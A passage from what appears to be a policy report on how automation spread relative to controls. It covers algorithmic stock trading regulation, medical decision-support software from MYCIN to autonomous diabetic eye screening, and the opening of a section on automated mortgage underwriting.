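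The SEC adopted Regulation NMS in 2005, and it took effect in 2007. Its central provision, the order protection rule, bars a market from executing trades at prices worse than the best quotes on other markets. In the example from WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), if one exchange displays an offer to sell at $29.99, another may not execute a sale at $30.00 without first sending an order to take the cheaper offer. But the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) explains that the rule protects only quotes that a computer can reach "immediately and automatically". Other markets could ignore a better price on the NYSE if a human on the floor had to respond to it, so the NYSE had to automate its quotes or lose their protection.

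Regulation NMS protects investors from bad prices but does nothing to limit the harm from a faulty algorithm, so this report treats it as a permissive rule. Angel and colleagues credit it with removing impediments to electronic trading, and report that the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 80% in January 2003 to 25.8% in December 2009.

Traflet and Gruver argue that high-frequency trading could not exist, or not on anything like its present scale, under the older rules and business practices. Competing exchanges create small price differences for fast traders to exploit. Brokers' duty to find the best price makes it easier to predict where they will send orders, and a fast firm can work out that price before the official data feed publishes it. Until 2007, the uptick rule stopped short sellers, who sell borrowed shares, from selling into a falling price. The SEC had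 removed several obstacles to high-frequency trading while trying to make markets fairer to small investors.

This historical argument has no comparison group. Computers became far cheaper over the same years, and Angel and colleagues put more weight on investors' demand for cheaper trading. Traflet and Gruver also rely a good deal on *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's 2014 polemic against high-frequency traders. The NYSE's phased introduction of automatic quotes in 2003 was a natural experiment and gives better evidence of cause. But Traflet and Gruver's claim about scale is hard to dismiss, because better computers alone could not have automated a market in which every trade had to pass through a person.

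In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the order protection rule, partly because markets are so automated and closely connected that it no longer seems necessary. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, objected that repeal could hurt retail investors, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*. An SEC official expects the repeal in the first quarter of 2027, according to Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026). Nobody expects specialists to return if the rule is repealed. A permissive rule can apparently help a technology spread and later become unnecessary to it.

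### How much of the market machines handled

Estimates of high-frequency trading come from research firms that had to decide for themselves which traders to count. TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading made up about 21% of US equity volume in 2005, 35% in 2007, 52% in 2008 and 61% in 2009. Aite Group, whose figures the SEC used in 2010, also estimated the share at above 60% in 2009. Rosenblatt estimated that high-frequency firms executed as much as two thirds of all US stock trades between 2008 and 2011, and about half by 2012.

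These figures agree well, but they may not measure high-frequency firms' share of all buying and selling. Rosenblatt also estimated that these firms traded about 3.25 billion shares a day in 2009. Angel and colleagues put total US volume that year at nearly 10 billion shares a day, which makes the firms' share about a third, not two thirds. Both numbers could be right if high-frequency firms were on one side of two thirds of trades. Because every trade has a buyer and a seller, the firms would then have done only a third of all the buying and selling.

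Whether high-frequency trading ever reached 50% depends on how it is counted. Algorithmic trading as a whole very likely did, because it also includes the execution algorithms of pension funds and other investors. SEC staff describe high-frequency trading as a large subset of computer-assisted trading, "but by no means all".

The date of the 10% mark matters more for the strong form of the claim. A logistic curve like Griliches's, drawn through the TABB figures for 2005 and 2008 and extended back, reaches 10% in about 2003 or 2004, whether the ceiling is 60% or 100%. That is after decimal prices but before Regulation NMS, so Regulation NMS cannot have started the growth, though it may have sped it up.

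### Trading without checks

Only brokers can be members of a US exchange. Other traders reach it through a broker, and some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, which is called sponsored access. If the broker did not check the orders before they reached the exchange, traders called it unfiltered or "naked" access.

Trading without a check was appealing because it was faster, and in high-frequency trading a firm that is slightly late may miss the trade. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the proposal for what became the Market Access Rule, includes estimates of how common this had become.

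| What is counted | Share of volume | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | More than 60% of US equity volume | Aite Group |
| All sponsored access | 50% of US equity volume | Aite Group |
| Unfiltered access only | 38% of US equity volume | Aite Group |
| Sponsored access on Nasdaq | Possibly more than 15% of Nasdaq volume | A Nasdaq executive |

If Aite was right, about three quarters of sponsored trading went through without any pre-trade check. The Nasdaq figure is a reason for caution, because if three quarters of that 15% was unchecked, the unchecked share on Nasdaq was only about 11%. The estimates cover different markets and perhaps use different definitions, and the SEC simply reported them. Even the lower figure is just above 10%.

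Fast algorithms could place 1,000 orders a second. The SEC calculated that if one malfunctioned and kept sending orders for 300 shares at $20 each, it could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. Smaller accidents were already happening. On 30 September 2008, erroneous orders from one market participant sent Google's shares down by as much as 93%. A year later, Southwest Securities reported a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a firm trading through it far exceeded its credit limit. The trading had continued despite alerts from the exchange during the day.

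Regulators had known about the risk for years. The NYSE and the brokers' self-regulatory body had told their members to control access to the market, but the guidance was mostly advisory. The technology was also available. The SEC estimated that a broker could upgrade an existing control system in two weeks or build one from scratch in about three months. Its estimates of initial costs add up to roughly $103 million for all brokers, compared with high-frequency trading revenues that TABB put at $7.2 billion for 2009. Although the controls were affordable, many firms did without them until a rule made them compulsory.

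### The Flash Crash and the rules of 2010 to 2018

On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, 600 of them in five minutes, and had recovered most of the loss by 3:07 pm. The official investigation traced the start of the plunge to a mutual fund company's execution algorithm, which was selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The company had set the algorithm to sell in proportion to recent trading volume, without regard to price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Investigators concluded that high-frequency trading had not caused the crash but may have made it worse.

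The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, more than three months before the Flash Crash, and adopted it six months after the crash. The rule's checks would not necessarily have stopped the fund's algorithm, which was following its owner's instructions. The crash may have made the rule easier to pass. All five commissioners voted for it on 3 November 2010, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*, whereas Regulation NMS had passed by three votes to two.

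The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) makes the broker responsible for automated checks on every order before it reaches the market. The checks must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, appear to have the wrong price or size, or break trading rules. Only authorised people may use the system, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Most brokers had to comply from July 2011.

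Other controls covered the whole market. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to create a consolidated audit trail of orders and trades. Price bands, phased in during 2013 and early 2014, prevent trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large stocks the limit is 5% during the main part of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses.

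The 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest US market makers, showed that a control may achieve little if it exists only on paper. Knight had paid for a study in which Angel, Harris and Spatt supported the proposed market access rule. In late July 2012, when the rule had been in force for a year, Knight began installing new order-routing software in stages but missed one of its eight servers. On 1 August, orders reaching that server activated old code that kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

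In October 2013, in its first enforcement order under the Market Access Rule, the SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders at the last point before they left the firm. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody had acted on them. The firm paid a $12 million penalty, about a fortieth of what the mistake had already cost it. The risk of ruin had not made Knight test its software properly, which is a problem for anyone who expects liability to make firms validate their systems.

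The EU has stricter testing requirements than the US. Since January 2018, the EU law MiFID II has required firms to test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them as they trade, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and assess their own compliance every year. The US rule requires brokers to review their controls but not to validate each algorithm, though banks have separate guidance on validating their models.

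### The four dates and what they rule out

| Kind of date | Algorithmic trading in US stocks |
|---|---|
| Capability | About 1987 for some stocks, on thin evidence |
| Permission | 1997 to 2001 for electronic venues and decimal prices; 2007 for the order protection rule |
| 10% of volume | About 2003 or 2004 |
| 50% of volume | About 2008, if trades with a high-frequency firm on either side count |
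| Control | Broker liability by 1989; binding pre-trade limits in 2011; a general duty to test algorithms in the EU from 2018, with no full US equivalent |

Algorithmic trading passed 10% of volume about seven years before binding pre-trade limits applied. Full control infrastructure, including validation, came even later. This is the clear counterexample to the strong form of the claim that controls set the pace, and it does not depend on the disputed figure for naked access.

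The dates also fit poorly with a simple capability explanation. About 16 years passed between Peterffy's terminal and the 10% mark. Part of that delay was surely technical, since a program that could trade a few Nasdaq stocks in 1987 could not have run the whole market. But the rapid growth came after the rules changed, so permission, together with the profits it made possible, fits the order of events best.

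Under the weak form, use should speed up once controls mature, or people should step back further. Neither happened in US trading. Rosenblatt's estimate of the high-frequency share fell from two thirds to about half by 2012, and TABB's estimate of revenue fell to $1.3 billion by 2014. The Congressional Research Service lists tougher competition, lower volumes and higher exchange fees among the explanations. This doesn't refute the weak form, because a technology that already handles most of a market has little room to grow. The controls may also have protected high-frequency trading from harsher measures. By 2014 members of Congress had introduced three bills to tax financial trades, and a second Flash Crash might have won the bills more support.

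### Did trading already have controls?

A defender of the controls claim can reply that trading had plenty of protection before 2010. Brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their identifiers, as NYSE guidance had set out by 1989. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and demand collateral. Exchanges can cancel obviously mistaken trades, and Nasdaq granted about 4,000 requests to do so in 2008. Most importantly, a firm that trades its own money bears its own losses, so it has a strong reason to avoid errors even if no regulator is watching.

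This argument has considerable merit, and it helps to explain why firms were willing to automate so early. But these protections were incomplete, and much of the growth occurred where they fell short. A trading firm bears its own losses only until its capital runs out, after which they fall on its broker and then possibly on the clearing house. Southwest Securities lost money on another firm's trading in this way. Angel and colleagues thought electronic trading had been very good for investors, but they warned that poorly capitalised brokers were letting electronic traders into the market without enough real-time checks.

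Cancelling a mistaken trade protects whoever made the mistake at the expense of people who thought they had a deal. It also isn't always possible. In 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. The exchange's rules did not allow cancellation, and the error cost the firm at least $225 million.

People who say that AI agents must wait for controls usually mean specific ones, such as operating limits and validation designed for machines, and algorithmic trading was in use before it had those. If general liability law and clearing also counted as mature controls, then controls would have come before the technology, and we could hardly use its history to test the claim. It would also follow that AI agents in many regulated firms already have the controls they need, since those firms are liable for their decisions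 too.

The reply does establish that trading was an unusually easy place to automate early. The adopter bears much of the loss from an error, the loss is money, and an exchange can sometimes reverse it, whereas a hospital cannot undo an operation. The case disproves the strong form as a universal law, but it is much weaker evidence about sectors where errors do lasting harm to other people.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

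The controls are still uneven. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Testing was weaker. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too narrow a range of market conditions, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms had a poor understanding of how those were developed. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. According to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA asked two of the firms to formally attest that they would make progress.

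Operating limits have matured faster than validation, perhaps because a limit on order size is easier to specify than a realistic simulation of a market panic. Firms continued trading while validation lagged.

The FCA's review does not mention AI. Firms were already using AI in algorithmic trading when the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), cited its "extended use" in a February 2026 briefing for national supervisors. ESMA placed AI within its guidance on the existing MiFID II rules, alongside pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, where national supervisors had been taking different approaches. One test is that firms should show their systems can handle twice their highest trading volume of the previous six months, as Linklaters explains in *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. The briefing is not binding, but CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing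 on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

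## Clinical decision support: from MYCIN to autonomous eye screening

Most medical software that helps with decisions gives advice, such as suggesting a drug or warning of an interaction, and a clinician chooses whether to act on it. A few programs make a diagnosis that no clinician checks before the patient hears it. Advice software spread through American hospitals after 2009, when the government began paying for electronic records. Autonomous diagnosis of one eye disease has been legal since 2018, and the first manufacturer of such software accepts liability for its mistakes. Yet a study of records up to 2023 found that fewer than one diabetic patient in a thousand had been tested this way.

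### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors often have to treat the likely microbes before the laboratory has identified the actual one. MYCIN used about 500 if-then rules to work out which microbes were likely and recommend drugs, as van Melle (1978) explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

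The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). If evidence e changes the probability of a conclusion h from P(h) to a higher value P(h|e), the factor is roughly

CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

A rule's certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raised the probability of an infection from 20% to 68% would have a factor of 0.6. The conditions in a rule could be uncertain too. MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by that of its least certain condition, so a doctor who was only 0.5 sure of the organism's shape would get support of 0.3 for *Bacteroides*. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of its builders' book on MYCIN, acknowledges that these numbers were not true probabilities and also reflected how important it was to treat a disease if the patient had it.

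MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It found every rule that could lead to an identification and tried to establish that rule's conditions, using further rules where it could and asking the doctor where it couldn't. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see what had led to a conclusion. A clinician could therefore check the program's reasoning step by step, and four decades later that ability became a legal test for advice software.

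### A blinded test against specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult past cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a trainee specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

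| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators approved | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

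MYCIN did about as well as the specialists. The evidence that it did better is weaker, because it beat the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The study's statistical test found differences among the ten prescribers as a group, and the student's low score may account for much of that. People had examined the patients and written the summaries beforehand, so the study did not test MYCIN with a busy doctor entering the case. The year 1979 is therefore a reasonable capability date for advice on treating meningitis, but not for medical advice in general.

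### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

By the time the evaluation appeared, MYCIN's builders had stopped developing the system. They had meant to test it on hospital wards but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly practical reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics.

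Two of the MYCIN team's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for expanding the program's medical knowledge was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on newer designs. Within five years, new antibiotics had made the program's advice out of date.

MYCIN's builders did not list liability among their reasons for abandoning the ward test, and the system never got far enough for a hospital or insurer to refuse it. Nobody had settled who would answer for a bad prescription, though, and Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the open questions, along with cost and doctors' acceptance.

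The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, is a rough test of the practical explanation. It advised on chemotherapy, and cancer doctors at Stanford began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. It replaced a form they already filled in by hand, took five to seven minutes per patient, and let them change any recommendation. Its builders mention no new liability rule. Better design probably made much of the difference, though ONCOCIN also had an easier task, because it could draw its rules from written treatment plans. Data entry was a problem elsewhere too, and two groups of researchers cited in *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* considered it the most limiting factor for such programs.

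### Alerts in electronic records

Electronic health records removed much of the typing, because the patient's drugs and test results were already in the computer. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors federal money to adopt these records. According to federal figures, the share of general hospitals with at least a basic electronic record rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015.

Some types of hospital, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, were ineligible for the payments, so they provide a comparison. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, found that adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference suggests that the payments added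 about 8 points a year, although psychiatric hospitals may differ from general ones in other ways that affect their demand for records.

To qualify, hospitals had to use certified software and switch on some decision support, but they did not have to show that its advice was right. The Act was therefore mainly permissive, since it paid for installation and left clinicians free to ignore the alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Alerts in Outpatient Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 drug alerts and found that clinicians overrode 53% of them. An earlier review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found override rates of 49% to 96%.

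Nanji and colleagues judged about half of the overrides in their sample to be appropriate, so many of the alerts were not worth following, and a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians were careless. Still, counting hospitals with alerts greatly overstates how much of the decision those hospitals had handed to a machine.

### The legal line between advice and a device

Software that counts as a medical device needs the FDA's permission unless the agency exempts it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took much advice software out of that category. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines, and support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently,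 rather than rely primarily on the software.

MYCIN would have had a good case for this exemption because it used no images and could display its rules. A program that reads photographs of the eye cannot qualify, however clearly it presents the basis for its output. In effect, the law accepts human sign-off in place of a validation study, as long as the human can judge the advice.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the exemption narrowly and generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. The agency relaxed this in January 2026, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The statute itself excludes image analysis from the exemption, so guidance cannot change that. Most hospitals had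 electronic records before Congress passed the exemption, so the exemption cannot explain why alerts spread.

Epic's sepsis tool shows what can happen when hospitals install advice software without independent testing. Hundreds of hospitals had the tool when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them. It missed another 1,709 cases. A doctor who followed up every alert would have investigated about eight patients for each one with sepsis.

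Without an outside audit, hospitals that relied on the developer's own results had no way to see that the tool predicted poorly. A required audit could have warned buyers, though it would not have made the tool more accurate. The lack of this requirement did not delay adoption. But clinicians still made the decisions, so the episode is weaker evidence about handing decisions over to software than unchecked algorithmic trading was.

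### An eye exam without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment prevents most of the resulting blindness if doctors find the damage early, so they usually recommend an eye exam every year. Fewer than two thirds of American patients with diabetes have one each year.

IDx-DR, which its maker Digital Diagnostics now calls LumineticsCore, lets primary care clinics perform the exam. A staff member photographs the retina with a robotic camera, and the software reports within minutes whether the patient has more than mild disease. No physician reviews the images first. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others come back for their next routine exam.

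In the pivotal trial of 900 primary care patients, the system correctly identified 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). If 100 patients in every 1,000 have the disease, the system will find about 87 of them, miss 13 and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist, so about half of its positive results will be correct. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, put that share at 12% to 51% for typical screening populations. False alarms take up specialists' time, but they do less harm than missed disease.

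In April 2018 the system became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to receive FDA authorisation. A competing system, EyeArt, followed in 2020 after a trial found 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity. By 2026 three systems had FDA approval, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

Digital Diagnostics employees state in *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023) that the service assumes liability for system failure or misdiagnosis. This shifts liability from the clinic to the vendor, which Hanhart and colleagues call exceptional because most AI vendors leave responsibility with physicians. The American Medical Association holds that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability, but its policy does not bind courts.

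Payment came last, with a billing code for automated retinal exams, 92229, that took effect in January 2021. Regional Medicare contractors initially set their own prices. Several paid $54.51, but the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio paid less, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology complained about in *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code*. Medicare then set a national rate for 2022. Within four years, the exam had FDA authorisation, a vendor willing to bear losses and a national price.

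### The analysis behind "under 5%"

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024) report that about 0.09% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening. Jukić, Pavan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, cite that study but report the share as fewer than 5% between 2019 and 2023. The study's figure near 5% is for eye imaging of any kind, most of which involved no AI.

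*Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues searched the records of almost five million diabetic patients at 62 US healthcare organisations.

| What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients with any of the eye-imaging codes, 2019–2023 | 209,673 of 4,959,890 (4.2%) |
| Uses of AI among imaging cases since 2021 | 3,440 of 154,136 (2.2%) |
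| AI exams per 100,000 diabetic patients, 2021 | 58.0 |
| AI exams per 100,000 diabetic patients, 2023 | 58.6 |
| Growth in remote imaging that people read, 2021–2023 | 185% |

The records come from participating organisations, not from a representative sample of patients. Many eye doctors also examine diabetic patients without taking a billable image, so the 4.2% understates how many had an exam, and the 2.2% is a poor measure of AI's share of all screening. If 60% of patients have an exam each year, 58.6 AI exams per 100,000 patients is about 0.1% of exams. Billing codes also miss unbilled AI exams, but the true share would have to be about a hundred times larger to reach the 10% mark.

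The lack of growth is more surprising than the low level, because remote imaging almost tripled over the same period. Clinics were therefore willing to photograph eyes and send the pictures to a person. More than 80% of the patients who had AI imaging lived in the South, which suggests a few health systems may account for much of the use.

The manufacturer reports a much larger presence, with systems in over 1,000 clinics, according to Hanhart and colleagues. Both accounts could be right. If 1,000 clinics each did 20 exams a month, they would examine 240,000 people a year, less than 1% of the more than 30 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes.

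Use was also low among privately insured adults. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the claims of about 16 million people from 2018 to 2023 for AI billing codes and found 14,133 uses by 8,272 patients. Annual use rose from 335 to 6,939, but three quarters of all uses were of one kind of software, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. All other services in the study combined, including retinal exams, accounted for 3,558 uses over the six years.

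The growth in heart-scan software, although from a very low base, shows that paid medical AI could spread in these years. Unlike in autonomous eye screening, a physician interprets the software's result. Medicare also paid hospitals roughly $1,000 for each heart-scan analysis, many times what it paid for an eye exam.

### What still held eye screening back

Missing controls probably don't explain why use stayed flat after 2021. The FDA had reviewed the system, the authorisation specified how clinics could use it, and the vendor bore the liability. If a lack of controls had been the main limit on use, use should have risen once the controls were in place.

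Low payment is a better explanation. Medicare's national rate for an autonomous exam in 2023 was $40.28, compared with $29.14 for images that a physician interprets and $17.35 for those that staff review. Glance (2025) quotes researchers who believe that this rate, together with the cost of cameras and IT, discourages primary care clinics. If the equipment, software and staff time cost a clinic $20,000 a year, it would need about 500 exams a year, or 41 a month, to break even. A clinic with few diabetic patients could not reach that number, however accurate the system was.

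Medicare's pricing method suits software badly. It adds up the physician's work, practice expenses, and malpractice insurance. An autonomous exam involves no physician's work, and the agency that runs Medicare has admitted that its method for calculating practice expenses does not fit AI well, as Dogra, Silva and Rajpurkar (2024) explain in *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*. The agency also rejected the value that the American Medical Association's pricing committee recommended, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*.

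Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, propose a different way to set the price. If a payer now spends v on each exam and a share c of patients has one, it could pay vc per patient to examine everyone without spending more in total. If half of patients now have an $80 exam, the price for screening everyone with AI would be $40. The article discloses that Abràmoff's company makes the eye-screening system. The formula keeps the payer's total spending from rising, but we can't tell from it whether a small clinic can cover its costs at that price.

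Payment alone cannot explain how much clinics used the system, because use varied widely under identical payment rules. Goldstein and colleagues followed four health systems for a year after they installed LumineticsCore. At one, use rose from 8 exams a month to 95 within three months of a clinician taking charge of the programme. At another, it rose from 16 to 79. Successful clinics identified patients before their visits, assigned trained staff to the camera and arranged referrals in advance. The machine and the manufacturer's promise to cover liability did not change.

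This is encouraging evidence that adoption depends on redesigning work, but it comes from the manufacturer and lacks a comparison group. The four systems together performed 174 exams a month at the end of the year, up from 89. That total equals the sum of the two improved figures (95 and 79), so either those two systems did not sustain their gains or the other two were performing almost no exams.

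Unreliable performance outside trials probably contributed too. Hanhart and colleagues report that 12% to 43% of images from cameras that do not require pupil-widening eye drops are too poor for the software to grade. With drops, the figure in one study was 3.4%. Jukić and colleagues cite a comparison of seven autonomous systems on real patients in which only one matched human graders on both sensitivity and specificity. A national programme in Thailand did better, with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity over 7,651 exams. Results vary a lot with the system, the camera and the person who uses it.

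Controls still had some effect by limiting which cameras clinics could use with the software. Optometry Today's *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024) quotes Shah and colleagues, who list FDA approval of AI software for imaging devices among the barriers, along with cost, awareness and integration. A clinic may own a good camera that the authorisation does not cover, and have to buy another. The restriction has a purpose, because software that works on one camera may do worse on another, but it adds to the cost of each exam.

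Patients do not seem to be the obstacle. In a paediatric setting, autonomous AI raised screening rates from 49% to 95%, according to the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins primary care sites, AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients going on to see an eye specialist. Abràmoff also co-authored that study.

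One practical barrier, connecting the software to clinical computer systems, may now be shrinking. Aeye Health, another maker, announced in 2026 that clinicians across the US could order its exam and receive the result inside Epic's record system, as Retinal Physician reports in *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*. MYCIN's builders had wanted a similar link to Stanford's laboratory computers but lacked the resources to build it.

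### Dates for advice and for autonomous diagnosis

| Kind of date | Advice that a clinician may ignore | Autonomous diabetic eye screening |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1979 for meningitis treatment, from written cases | By 2018, with weaker results in some clinics |
| Permission | Federal payments for records under the 2009 Act; exemption from device rules in 2016 | Authorisation in April 2018; billing code in 2021; national Medicare rate in 2022 |
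| Control | No date: clinicians are liable, but exempt software has no general duty of validation | About 2018, if the manufacturer's contract counts as a settled rule on liability |
| 10% | About 2009, counting hospitals with basic electronic records | Not reached by 2023 |
| 50% | About 2012 or 2013, on the same count | Not reached by 2023 |

The dates for advice are rough because they are based on counts of hospitals rather than decisions, and a basic electronic record does not always include useful alerts. Most drug alerts also do something much simpler than choosing a treatment, so they are not strictly descendants of MYCIN. The 30-year gap therefore does not cleanly measure how long one technology took to be adopted, but it does show that advice could spread widely without mature validation, as long as a clinician still made the decision.

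Eye screening is the more direct test because the machine makes the diagnosis. Capability and controls arrived at about the same time, and payment followed within four years, but use did not take off. This counts against any forecast that treats mature controls as sufficient. It does not contradict the strong form of the controls claim, because hospitals may not have considered the system at all without controls. The payment explanation also needs qualifying, since a billing code was not enough at the price Medicare set, whereas computer-aided mammography spread quickly once Medicare paid for it.

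### Note-taking software and chatbots

AI note-taking spread much faster than autonomous eye screening. The software listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical record, which the doctor corrects and signs. It needs no device review if it only documents the visit. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney et al., 2025) reports that more than 7,000 physicians at the Permanente Medical Group in California used it in about 2.5 million visits in just over a year. The 62 organisations in the retinal study recorded 3,440 AI eye exams in three years.

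AI note-taking has advantages over eye screening besides the lack of device review. It needs no special camera, is useful at almost every visit, and benefits the doctors who have to adopt it. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (Changaris and Niameh, 2026) reports that doctors may spend one to two hours on records and other computer work for every hour with patients, and that early evaluations found AI cut documentation time by 20% to 30%. Insurers generally don't pay separately for an AI-drafted note, so the time savings alone seem to have been enough for doctors to adopt it. This suggests that eye screening needed a billing code mainly because it offered clinics few other benefits.

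Medical chatbots have reached even more people. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenEvidence, a company whose chatbot answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, claimed in 2025 that over 40% of US physicians used it daily. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and neither separates minor questions, such as those about vitamins, from serious ones, such as those about chest pain. With both chatbots, a person still decides what to do with the answer.

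These systems may now be able to do far more than advise on one disease. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI presented a study, published in *Science*, in which its diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

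This was a harder test than MYCIN's because the system had to decide what to ask instead of starting from a complete summary. But the patients were still simulated, and in a hospital a generalist would normally consult a specialist on such a hard case. The study is strong evidence of diagnostic ability, but it does not establish when AI became capable enough for clinical practice.

A gap that large also makes the Cures Act's distinction between advice and a device harder to maintain. The Act's exemption for advice depends on a clinician being able to review a recommendation and reject it if it is wrong. A physician who would diagnose 36% of cases correctly may understand the reasoning of a system that diagnoses 83% correctly, but will often be poorly placed to overrule it.

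## Automated underwriting of mortgages and consumer credit

Underwriting is the decision whether to lend to an applicant, and on what terms. Mortgage underwriters weigh what Zhao, in *Underwriting*, calls the "three Cs": credit (has the applicant repaid past debts?), capacity (will income cover the payments?) and collateral (is the house worth enough if the borrower stops paying?). In the United States, software now does much of this weighing within minutes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy most ordinary American mortgages, released their underwriting software in 1995, and about five years later it handled half of the loans they bought.

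Programmers tried two approaches. An expert system copies the rules of experienced underwriters, much as MYCIN copied those of doctors. A statistical scorecard doesn't depend on how underwriters think. Its builders collect thousands of old loans, record which ones went unpaid, and estimate how much each fact known at the time of application changed the odds. A common form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

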